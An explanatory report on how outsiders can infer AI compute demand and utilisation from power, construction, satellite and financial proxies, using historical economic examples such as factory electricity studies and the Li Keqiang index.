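# Inferring AI compute demand from construction, electricity, freight and investment data

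## What is AI compute demand, and why can outsiders not see it?

AI compute demand is the amount of calculation on AI chips that users would buy at a given price, whether or not anyone can supply it. AI chips are processors that do many multiplications in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links. The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, using a large body of text, images or other data. Inference runs the finished model each time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a coding agent a task.

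Electricity utilities, lenders, chip makers and governments plan around AI compute demand, but hardly any of them can observe it. They can observe building sites, power use, chip shipments and company accounts. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for a hidden one, and anyone who uses one here needs to know which of four hidden quantities it represents.

### Installed, in service, used and wanted

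Suppose a company buys 100 chips and installs them in a data centre. The utility has not finished the substation, so only 80 of the chips have power. On average, 50 of those 80 are busy. At the current price, customers want to use 120.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Chips delivered and mounted in a data centre, running or not | 100 | The owner; outsiders can estimate it |
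| Capacity in service | Installed chips that have power, cooling and networking and can take work | 80 | The operator; outsiders can estimate it less well |
| Capacity used | Chips in service that are doing work | 50 | The operator, if it measures |
| Capacity wanted | What users would buy at the current price | 120 | Nobody in full |

Utilisation is the share of capacity in service that is doing work. In this example, it is 50 of 80 chips, or 62.5%. An analyst who divides by all 100 installed chips gets 50% and wrongly attributes the lower figure to a lack of customers, when 20 of the chips are out of service because a substation is late.

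The company has 30 powered chips standing idle even though customers want 40 more than it has in service. Timing explains part of this, because 50 is an average over day and night and customers crowd into the same hours. Reservations explain more, because a customer can hold chips for next week's work and leave them idle today. Debo Ray, founder of the infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld that this results in teams waiting for chips to run experiments while idle ones sit in their own company's clusters (*FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*, 2026).

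When buyers want more at the current price than sellers can supply, sellers must ration. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did so in 2026. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic began counting work between 5am and 11am Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' usage limits, to shift some of it to quieter hours. In May Anthropic rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, from Elon Musk's xAI, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to *xAI’s Colossus 1 supercomputer was only running at 11% utilization* (King of Computer Media, 2026). Anthropic immediately doubled one usage limit and dropped a peak-hour restriction. This is good evidence that demand had exceeded the capacity in service, but it does not show by how much, because nobody recorded the requests that subscribers never made.

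If customers in the example had wanted 60 chips instead of 120, the company would have overbuilt, but outsiders would have seen the same building and chip order.

Comparing chip counts also requires a common unit, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. This report uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the compute available to each leading developer, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. A fleet's H100e total measures its rated capacity, whether or not the chips are in use.

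IT power is the electricity that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by its IT power, so a site that draws 120 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of equipment has a PUE of 1.2.

### Why use and unmet demand stay hidden

Operators treat their usage as a trade secret. A rival who knew how many chips a developer had, how heavily it used them and how many customers it served could estimate that developer's costs and room to cut prices. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose even which chips they have, so it often has to work from power capacity and spending. The best-known usage figure for a leading developer, discussed below, became public because someone described an internal memo to reporters.

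Private contracts also obscure demand. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and similar companies. The chips therefore appear in the provider's accounts, although the customer uses them. A customer with a reserved cluster usually pays for it whether or not the chips run, so even the provider's revenue reflects reservations more than use.

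A single fleet also serves several purposes. Meta runs advertising and recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and it said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 that most of its capital spending supported the core business (quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data*). Much of Google's compute is unavailable to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or assigns it to other internal uses. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, made more than half its money by renting out compute. When Colossus 1 passed from xAI to Anthropic, the building, the chips and the grid connection stayed where they were, so satellite images from before and after the deal would not show who used the site or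 what for.

National statistics agencies ask factories how much of their capacity they use, but none publishes an equivalent figure for AI chips. A survey might not get good answers, because many operators lack a reliable number themselves. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to measure efficiency from counters inside the chips, because the figures that individual programs reported were prone to error. Used across large fleets, the new measure revealed a training job whose efficiency had fallen by a factor of 2.5.

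### Three measures called utilisation

People in the industry use "utilisation" for at least three ratios. In the example, customers might have reserved 76 of the 80 chips in service. The 50 busy chips might run at 40% of their rated speed. The operator could then truthfully report utilisation of 95% (chips reserved), 62.5% (chips busy) or 25% (share of the fleet's peak calculation speed).

The share of chips reserved, called the allocation rate, is the easiest measure to record because the software that assigns chips keeps a list of reservations. It is also the furthest from the work the chips do. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites records from the Chinese company Alibaba in which users had reserved some of the idle chips, while others were idle because they were scattered across machines or had no ordinary processors available to work with them. The paper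 adds that a higher allocation rate does not necessarily produce more useful output.

Monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard one, measure the share of time a chip is busy. nvidia-smi counts a chip as busy whenever it is running any program, however small. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), which comes from the team behind a university cluster's monitoring system, points out that a job occupying one of an Nvidia A100's 108 processing units can register as 100% utilisation.

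The share of peak speed usually goes by the name model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, where FLOPs are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) ÷ rated peak operations per second.

A token is a word or piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 trillion operations. An H100 rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second could train on at most about 400 tokens a second. If it trains on 175, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 43%.

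No real job reaches 100% utilization, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The percentage also depends on which speed counts as 100%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a training run on 128 H100s reached 558 trillion operations per second on each chip. That is 56% of the rated 16-bit peak, and 70% of the 794.5 trillion that engineers consider achievable in practice. An H100's rated 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, so the same run used about 28% of the 8-bit capacity on which the H100e unit is based.

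The busy share can be far higher than MFU. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 training tests on six types of chip. When processing one example at a time, the Nvidia chips were busy 40–55% of the time but achieved only about 1% of peak speed. With 128 examples at a time, their busy share approached 90% and MFU rose to 28–44%, depending on the chip. AMD's MI210 registered 100% busy throughout.

### Why the published figures for 2026 disagree

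The lowest widely quoted number is 5%, from Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026). Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The company measured tens of thousands of clusters on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds (23,000, according to TechNewsWorld), with chip data running to April 2026. The 5% appears to measure activity, since Cast AI describes it as capacity 20 times what workloads use at any given moment. Elsewhere the same report charts "utilization" of 200–300%, which makes sense only as chips requested divided by chips provided.

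Cast AI sells autonomous optimisation, which it calls "the only rational response" in its press release (Cast AI, 2026). It took the measurements before the firms in the sample switched its automation on, so the baseline is clean, but the sample consists of firms that had come to a seller of efficiency software. The customers it names include BMW, Cisco and Swisscom. Such companies often keep chips ready for bursts of requests, and some hoard them for fear of not getting them back. Individual clusters also varied widely around the average, and one cluster of 136 Nvidia H200s sustained 49%. The 5% average is believable for ordinary corporate clusters, but it cannot be extended to the fleets of OpenAI or Google, which hold far more of the world's compute.

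VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* reported that 86% of firms running their own chips put their utilisation at 50% or less. The article mentions 573 respondents, but they were spread over five surveys. The 86% comes from the infrastructure survey, which had 107 respondents from organisations with more than 100 employees and was conducted in June 2026, according to VentureBeat's *The AI compute gap* (2026). Only respondents whose firms had their own chips could answer this question, so the figure is based on at most 107 firms. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, benefits from striking headlines, but unlike Cast AI it does not sell a product for reducing idle chips.

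These were managers' own estimates, and a manager might have had any of the three measures in mind. The result is also imprecise. If 86% of firms are between 0 and 50%, and the other 14% are between 50% and 100%, the average across firms could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. Cast AI's 5% is just below that range, and the difference in samples could easily explain the gap.

The xAI figure comes from an internal memo. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported, by early May 2026, that the company's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks across some 500,000 Nvidia chips. Its source was a person who had seen the data in the memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. King of Computer Media attributes the memo to xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, who called the number "embarrassingly low" and set a target of 50%. Nicolls would have had no motive to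 overstate the number, since he wanted engineers to improve it.

Some outlets then read 11% of peak speed as 11% of the chips. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, converted the figure into about 60,000 chips in use, and King of Computer Media wrote that 89% of the computing power was going unused. This does not follow, because Enskat and Wiesner's tests show that a chip can be busy half the time or more at an MFU of 1%. The two readings also lead to opposite forecasts, since a company with 89% of its chips idle has no need to buy more, while one whose chips are all busy at 11% of peak needs better software and may also need more chips.

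Mujtaba compared the 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google but gave no source for either figure. Meta's figure matches one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on that model. If that is the source, 43% was the best of several configurations in one carefully tuned training job, on about 8,000 chips. On 16,000 chips the figure was 41%. Google's figure may come from its 2022 paper on the PaLM model, which gave 46.2% for a training run on TPUs. If these are the sources, both figures are developers' reports on their own engineering, and neither describes a company's fleet in 2026.

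A company-wide average includes failed jobs, small experiments and pauses while researchers study results, while a figure for a single tuned run excludes most of that time. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. On a like-for-like measure, the gap between xAI and its rivals is therefore probably smaller than 11% against 43% suggests. xAI's 11% still looks poor. A researcher at a rival told The Information that it was "appallingly low", but added that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40%.

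### What makes a proxy usable

A usable proxy has a known link to the hidden quantity, a stable ratio to it, and a known delay between the two. Electrical power has a well-understood physical link to computation, but the ratio varies. Enskat and Wiesner found that a chip's power draw rises in a nearly straight line with its MFU when arithmetic limits its speed, but each extra percentage point of MFU added 1.2 watts on AMD's MI210 and 4.5 watts on Nvidia's A100. Fitting one line to each type of chip gave an average error in predicted power of around 10%, and fitting a separate line to each combination of chip, number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together) reduced it to about 1%.

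An outsider has to work backwards from power to calculation, usually without knowing the chip mix or the batch size, so the estimate can be badly wrong. When the chips in the tests processed one example at a time, they drew about 60% of the power they drew with batches of 128, but MFU fell below 1.3%. Someone who knew only the electricity use would have greatly overestimated the amount of calculation.

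Power use responds immediately, but chip sales precede the chips' use by a deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its entry into service. In a fast-growing industry, a small error in estimating this lag causes a large error in estimating capacity. If the total number of chips ever sold doubles every year and each chip takes six months to enter service, about 71% are in service at any moment. With a three-month lag, the share is about 84%.

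## How have economists inferred activity from electricity, freight and lending?

Economists faced the same problem with factories long before data centres. Statisticians counted the machines that companies owned, but hardly anyone recorded how many hours the machines ran, so economists used electricity consumption as a proxy. Later they added rail freight and bank lending to track whole economies whose official figures came late or looked unreliable. They could often check the proxy against an independent measurement, which analysts of AI compute can rarely do.

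### American factory motors in 1954

Murray Foss's *The Utilization of Capital Equipment* (1963) estimated how many hours a week American factories ran their machinery in 1954. Electric motors did about 88% of the mechanical work in factories, so motor hours were a fair guide to machine hours. Nobody had recorded either, but the census of manufactures had collected the total horsepower of installed motors and the total electricity that factories consumed.

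| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motors in place at the end of 1954 | Census count | 94.1 million horsepower |
| Electricity they could use in a year of non-stop running | × 8,760 hours × 0.746 kilowatts per horsepower ÷ 0.9 | 683.3 billion kWh |
| Electricity that factories consumed for all purposes | Census total, adjusted | 221.1 billion kWh |
| Electricity that drove motors | × 64.6% | 142.7 billion kWh |
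| Utilisation | 142.7 ÷ 683.3 | 20.9% |
| Equivalent 40-hour weeks | 20.9% × 4.2 | 0.88 |

A full week of 168 hours contains 4.2 forty-hour shifts, so 20.9% comes to 0.88 of one shift, or about 35 hours.

Foss took 8,760 hours a year as the maximum, although no factory reaches it. This choice affects only the scale, and a lower maximum would have given a higher percentage. Foss divided by 0.9 on the assumption that motors lose 10% of their electricity as heat. Because the 1954 census had left out motors of less than one horsepower, Foss added 2.5% for them, based on a 1951 British census. The calculation also treats every running motor as fully loaded. A motor that runs all year at half its rated power counts the same as one that runs at full power for six months, so the 20.9% combines how long machines ran with how much of their peak power they used. The estimate excludes machinery driven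 directly by steam or petrol engines, and equipment such as furnaces and ovens.

The motor share is the least certain input. Factories also use electricity for lighting, heating and electrolysis, and nobody had measured the split for 1954. Foss applied the motor shares from a 1945 Federal Power Commission survey to each industry's 1954 consumption. These shares ranged from 20% in nonferrous metals to 94% in petroleum and coal products. If the true average had been 60% instead of 64.6%, the utilisation estimate would have been 19.4%. Foss also had to subtract 26.6 billion kWh that went to nuclear energy, more than a tenth of the recorded total. Including it at the same motor share would have raised the estimate to 23.4%.

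Foss repeated the calculation for 397 separate industries, and almost none exceeded the possible maximum of 100%. The exceptions were mostly industries such as aluminium, where electricity is a raw material. This is a weak test, because an estimate below 100% can still be wrong. Comparing the estimate with employment by shift was a stricter test. In 1959–60, 77.2% of production workers in metropolitan areas worked the first shift. If every machine ran on that shift, and the number running later was proportional to the number of workers, the average machine ran for 40 ÷ 0.772 = 51.8 hours a week. Foss adjusted this figure back to 1954 and deducted time for holidays and empty workstations, which gave 41.7 hours. That is almost a fifth more than the 35 hours estimated from electricity use, and Foss could not determine the direction of the remaining errors.

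Foss cared more about the change since 1929 than about the level, and the method measures change better. An error that stays the same from year to year, such as a motor share that is always too high, cancels out when one year is divided by another. Utilisation was 15.9% in 1929 and had risen by 31% by 1954. In cotton textiles, Foss could check the estimated change directly, because the Census Bureau collected the hours that spindles ran. Between 1939 and 1954, spindle utilisation rose by 41%, against 34% from the electricity calculation, so the two measures diverged by only about 5%.

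### Machines multiplied by hours

Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (1995), in *Capital Utilization and Returns to Scale*, put the same idea into an equation:

E = φ × H × K

E is electricity consumption, K is the stock of machines, H is the number of hours each one runs, and φ (phi) is the electricity a machine uses per hour. If φ is constant, 5% more electricity means 5% more machine-hours. The equation still holds if machines speed up instead of running longer, provided that electricity use rises with speed.

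Economists turned to electricity data after trying to explain short-run changes in output by hours worked and the stock of machines. The machines seemed not to matter, because companies switch them off in a recession instead of scrapping them. In US data for 1972–1992, quarterly growth in output had a correlation of only 0.09 with growth in the capital stock, but 0.72 with growth in industrial electricity use.

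When Burnside and colleagues measured capital input by the capital stock, they estimated that 1% more working hours raised output by 1.23%, while 1% more capital lowered it by 0.32%, a figure they could not distinguish from zero. When they used electricity consumption instead, the estimates were 0.54% for labour and 0.30% for capital. For manufacturing alone, they were 0.69% and 0.31%, close to the shares of national income that go to labour and capital.

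The correction also changed their estimates of productivity, the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain. Productivity had seemed to surge in every boom. With the usual income shares as weights, its correlation with output growth was 0.87 when they measured capital by the stock of machines, and 0.06 when they used electricity. With weights estimated from the data, the correlation using electricity was 0.31. Much of the apparent improvement in technology during booms came from running existing machinery for longer hours.

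All this depends on φ, which may not be constant. Burnside and colleagues noted that the ratio of electricity to capital may drift, for instance as companies come to own more equipment and fewer buildings. They suggested letting φ change over time in a predictable way, which works for a steady trend but not for a sudden change of technology.

The other problem is overhead capital, which a company needs however much it produces. In a published comment on Burnside and colleagues, Susanto Basu gave the example of a factory building, which the company pays for around the clock whether it works one shift or three. Structures made up about 40% of manufacturing capital. If their contribution is fixed and machine hours fall by half, electricity use also falls by half, but total capital services fall by only 30%. Allowing for overhead capital and overhead staff, Basu raised the estimated increase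 in output from a 1% increase in all inputs from about 0.9% to 1.28%. Equipment that draws power while idle, as AI chips do, causes the opposite error, because electricity use then falls by less than activity.

A direct test of the proportionality assumption was inconclusive. Burnside and colleagues compared electricity use with a survey-based measure of the hours that manufacturing capital was in use. They estimated that 1% more machine-hours went with 1.23% more electricity, and could not reject the 1% that their equation requires. But they had only about a dozen annual observations, and the margin of error ran from roughly 0.15% to 2.3%. Discussing the paper, Julio Rotemberg pointed out that no available data could identify this number.

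Robert Hall objected that large computers already ran 24 hours a day, with a small staff at night, so their hours did not follow the production line's electricity use. He described them as "not very electricity- or labor-intensive; they are just expensive". In an AI data centre, computers are both the main equipment and the main electrical load, so this mismatch largely disappears.

### The Federal Reserve's power survey

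For decades, the US Federal Reserve used factories' electricity consumption to help estimate its monthly index of industrial production. Many industries cannot report their physical output every month, so the Fed estimated output from electricity use for some of them and from production workers' hours for others. Burnside and colleagues calculated that, averaged over manufacturing industries, about 43% of the index was based on physical output, 31% on electricity and 26% on worker hours.

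The Federal Reserve let the ratio of output to electricity use vary over time. Census data later supplied actual annual production for most industries, so the Fed needed electricity data only to estimate how output moved within the year. This gave errors in the ratio little time to grow.

Because the monthly index was itself partly based on electricity use, anyone who compared it with factory electricity was partly comparing electricity with itself. Burnside and colleagues therefore repeated their work with annual data, and with 26 industries whose output the Federal Reserve measured in physical units such as tons, gallons and pairs of shoes. In annual data for manufacturing, the correlation between electricity and output growth was 0.88, higher than the 0.80 in quarterly data, so the link did not come only from this overlap. In the 26 industries, electricity still helped to explain output,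 but unexplained productivity growth had a correlation of about 0.8 with output, so the result for the whole economy did not carry over to single industries.

The survey was voluntary, and it ended because companies stopped answering it. By 2004 its coverage was nearly 40% below the 1993 peak, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*. The Federal Reserve still used the power data to estimate output in twenty industries. In November 2005 it switched those estimates to production-worker hours and revised them back to 1997, and in December it published the last survey data. A proxy can therefore fail even when its physical link to activity is sound, because companies may stop reporting the data. Any estimate of compute that depends on what operators choose to disclose carries the same risk.

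### Li Keqiang's three indicators

In China, economists turned to proxies because many distrusted the official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the US ambassador that he judged the province's economy by its electricity, rail freight and bank loans. He said GDP figures were "for reference only". Li thought the freight figures were reliable because railways charge by weight, and the loan figures because regulators monitor lending. WikiLeaks published the ambassador's account, and *The Economist* combined the three series into a Li Keqiang index, as Peter Cai recounted for the Lowy Institute.

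The usual version of Li's index gives the three growth rates equal weight, though no evidence supports doing so. The weighting mattered in 2015, when freight was shrinking fast but lending was still growing at 12–13% a year. Official GDP growth was 6.8% at the end of that year. Wall Street analysts who combined parts of the index with other data often put the true figure below 5%, and some put it below 3%.

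Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017), writing on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, used satellite measurements of light at night to look for better weights. Places generally grow brighter as their economies grow. Weather and the atmosphere distort the readings, but those distortions are unrelated to mistakes or manipulation in Chinese statistics. They used a regression to find the combination of electricity, freight and loan growth that best matched the growth of light across provinces and over time. As long as the errors in the light readings are unrelated to the errors in the other series, its coefficients are proportional to the best weights for predicting true growth.

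Clark and colleagues found that loans should have six to eight times the weight of rail freight, with electricity in between. Using these weights, they found that growth after 2012 was never much lower than the official rate, and that growth far below 6% at the end of 2015 was very unlikely. They used the lights only to set the relative weights. To express the index as GDP growth, they matched its level and trend to official GDP before 2012, so they could test whether the official figures had become less accurate after that date, but not whether the earlier ones were right.

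*Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019) uses other countries' reported exports to China and Hong Kong as a benchmark, because they show changes over time more precisely. Foreign customs offices collect these figures, so Chinese officials cannot adjust them. Imports are also a good guide to activity elsewhere. The correlation between import growth and GDP growth is almost 0.8 in countries with the best statistics and 0.36 in those with the worst.

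They tested 14 Chinese indicators after removing each one's long-run trend. They fitted each indicator's relationship to imports on data up to 2015, tested it on data from 2016–2018, and averaged the errors from the two periods. An error of about 1 on their scale means that the indicator is no help.

| Indicator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.68 |
| Rail freight | 0.80 |
| Official GDP | 0.85 |
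| Bank lending | 0.93 |
| Li's three indicators combined | 0.61 |
| All 14 combined | 0.56 |
| Best eight combined | 0.50 |

Li's combination did better than any single indicator, including official GDP. Adding more series helped only if they shared one set of weights based on how they moved together. When Fernald and colleagues gave each of the 14 series its own coefficient, the model fitted chance patterns in the earlier period, and its error rose from 0.34 in the years used for fitting to 0.57 afterwards. When they first combined the 14 series into one common index, the error was 0.52 in the fitting years and 0.49 afterwards.

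Lending ranked first in one test and near the bottom in the other. Fernald and colleagues' explanation was that the Chinese government expands lending to counter slowdowns, so national lending often rises when growth is weak. Clark's regression removed changes that affected all of China at once, so it compared provinces with one another. A province where lending grows faster than elsewhere is probably growing faster too, but this does not make national lending a guide to whether the country's growth is speeding up. Similarly, a power ratio that separates busy data centres from quiet ones may be a poor guide to how compute use changes from year to year.

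### When services grow faster than industry

The best-known objection to the Li index came from Li himself, who wrote in *The Economist* as premier that electricity, rail cargo and credit were becoming less relevant as the economy changed. The economist Nicholas Lardy, quoted in the Lowy Institute article, explained that health care, education, entertainment and travel create little or no demand for electricity or freight. Services made up about 42% of Chinese GDP when Li spoke to the ambassador and more than 50% by the end of 2015.

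Suppose industry and services each produce 50 units of output, and that a unit of industrial output takes four units of electricity while a unit of services takes one. Total electricity use is 250 units. If services then grow by 10% while industrial output stays the same, total output rises by 5%, but electricity use rises by only 2%, to 255. An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio of electricity to output would estimate growth at 2% and might suspect the government of overstating it.

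Fernald and colleagues still found electricity to be the best single indicator. But they removed slow trends, such as the shift to services, from every series before comparing them, so their result does not refute the objection. They also judged the indicators against imports, which reflect goods more than services. In US data, import growth has a correlation of 0.9 with growth in goods output and 0.5 with growth in services. Electricity can therefore track China's booms and slumps well but still give the wrong average growth rate over a decade.

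### Ten weekly series and one index

When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, official GDP figures were months away. *Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) combined ten series that appear every week or so: retail sales, consumer confidence, new and continuing claims for unemployment benefit, temporary staffing, income tax withheld from pay, steel production, fuel sales, rail traffic and electricity output.

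To remove most seasonal effects, they compared each week with the same week a year earlier. They then put the ten series on a common scale, so that a volatile series would not dominate. The underlying model treats each one as the sum of two parts:

series = weight × common component + its own noise

A strike may reduce steel output and a heatwave may raise electricity use, but a recession moves nearly everything. Lewis and colleagues estimated this shared movement as the first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation in all ten series, in this case about 55%. Continuing unemployment claims had the largest weight in absolute terms, –0.41, which is negative because claims rise when the economy shrinks. Rail traffic had a weight of 0.34 and electricity 0.12, the smallest of the ten.

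The common component has no natural unit, so Lewis, Mertens and Stock scaled it by regressing annual GDP growth on it. They explained in *U.S. Economic Activity During the Early Weeks of the SARS-Cov-2 Outbreak* (2020) that a reading of 2% means that GDP would be 2% higher than a year earlier if the week's conditions lasted for a whole quarter.

Averaged over each quarter, the index alone accounted for 84% of the variation in annual GDP growth between 2008 and 2019. Adding the two previous quarters' GDP growth raised this to 89%. The pandemic then tested the index on data not used to set its weights. Sixteen days after the end of June 2020, the index implied that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 33.1% in the second quarter. The first official estimate, published two weeks later, was a fall of 32.9%, which was subsequently revised to 31.7%.

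The index was much less accurate in calmer times. The method that came so close in 2020 had implied a fall of 1.6% in the first quarter of 2019, when GDP grew at a rate of 2.9%. Its typical error for quarterly growth over 2010–2019 was 2.4 percentage points, about the size of normal growth. With errors this large, the index can detect a collapse but cannot reliably distinguish a good quarter from a mediocre one. For growth over a full year, its typical error was 0.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the government's first estimate.

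The Dallas Fed still publishes the index. On November 25, 2026 it reported that the index's 13-week average was 3.13% (Dallas Fed, 2026), while GDP growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.29%. The gap is not necessarily an error, because more than half of those 13 weeks fall in the fourth quarter. It could also reflect what the index measures. MNI's *Dallas Fed WEI Surges In Latest Week* (2026) said in February that the index seemed to follow domestic demand more closely than it followed GDP.

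### Choosing weights, and revising them

Electricity and freight have no fixed value as indicators. Their weights changed with the country, the benchmark and the question.

| Method | Electricity | Rail freight | Bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to night-time lights across Chinese provinces | Between the other two | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
| Match to trading partners' exports to China over time | Best of 14 | 6th of 14 | 11th of 14 |
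| Common component of ten US series | Lowest weight of ten | 5th-highest weight of ten | Not included |

US electricity probably has a low weight in the index because the series includes households, whose use depends heavily on the weather. The index hardly changed when Lewis and colleagues left out electricity, rail traffic and tax receipts together.

The weights in a principal component depend only on how the series move together, so they don't show what causes the shared movement. If every proxy for AI compute rose because investors were enthusiastic, their common component would measure that enthusiasm. To link the index to the activity it is meant to measure, economists need an outside benchmark whose errors are unrelated to those of the proxies. The Federal Reserve used annual production data, and researchers studying Chinese growth used satellite data and foreign customs records. A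 second estimate of compute use built from the same power data would share the proxies' errors, so it could not serve as a benchmark.

The link also needs to be rechecked over time, because the best indicators change. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, preferred an index of electricity, rail freight, raw materials supply and retail sales. They chose this index using only data from after a break they had found around 2008. Four years later, with more data and a broader measure of exports, the same economists preferred a set of eight indicators. The new set dropped raw materials supply but kept retail sales, even though retail sales ranked last of the 14 indicators when tested alone.

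Older data can improve predictions despite drift. In the 2019 paper, Fernald and colleagues estimated each of 16,383 possible combinations of indicators twice, once with data starting in 2000 and once with data starting in 2008. The shorter history predicted 2016–2018 better in only about 7% of cases. Recent data reflect the present economy better, but a shorter sample makes the estimated weights less precise, and here the loss of precision mattered more.

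Analysts of AI compute have a short history and very few benchmarks. Enskat and Wiesner's tests relate power to computation on single chips under controlled conditions. The best public figure for a leading developer's whole fleet is the 11% from xAI's memo, which covers a few weeks at one company.

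## What do building sites, permits and construction spending show?

Because outsiders cannot observe a company's chips in use, researchers use evidence from construction to estimate how much computing capacity a site will have and when it will enter service. A large AI data centre takes a year or more to build, needs permits from local government, and usually has cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The US Census Bureau also estimates monthly spending on data centre construction.

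### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds sites for its public database of large AI data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Warehouses look similar to data centres from above, so the researchers check for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

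The researchers then use satellite images to date the stages of construction. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land clearing begins and when roofs go on, but too coarse to show a fan. To count fans, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Large sites open one building at a time, so each building needs its own dates.

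Air-quality permits can help estimate a site's peak power. Developers need them because backup generators usually burn diesel, and the permits list the number of generators and their power. Developers often install enough backup to cover a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less, so estimates based on generators alone can be too low.

The main estimate comes from cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a building's cooling capacity has to roughly match the power of its equipment. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a regression that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert the result into electrical power:

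IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity rather than the usual average over time. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and 1.4 for everyone else.

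One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The regression gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 MW (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts), which is within 1% of the regression's estimate.

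Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power must therefore be between 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 MW. A further formula converts IT power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. Suppose the Omaha building has 190 MW of IT power and holds only chips rated at 1,000 watts. Each chip then needs 1,740 watts, so the building can run about 109,000 of them. If each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as Google's TPUv7 is, the building has about 250,000 H100e. If the chips draw the same power but are half as fast as the TPUv7, it has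 about 125,000.

An error in the chip type can therefore matter as much as an error in the power, and images do not show which chips a site uses. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the building's owner was buying, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after their sale. For a Microsoft site in operation by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia B200s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Because chips improve quickly, an analyst who assumed that compute grew in line with power would have underestimated its growth.

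When a company discloses how many chips a site has, Epoch AI can estimate the site's IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and an IT overhead of 1.14. It trusts this estimate more than the one from cooling, but can rarely make it.

### How far off the estimates are

The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch AI had for comparison. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest error was originally higher and the researchers tuned the model using the same reference values. Some of those values were also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips.

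A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 190 MW, that range is 136–266 MW. Based on product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how its owner runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

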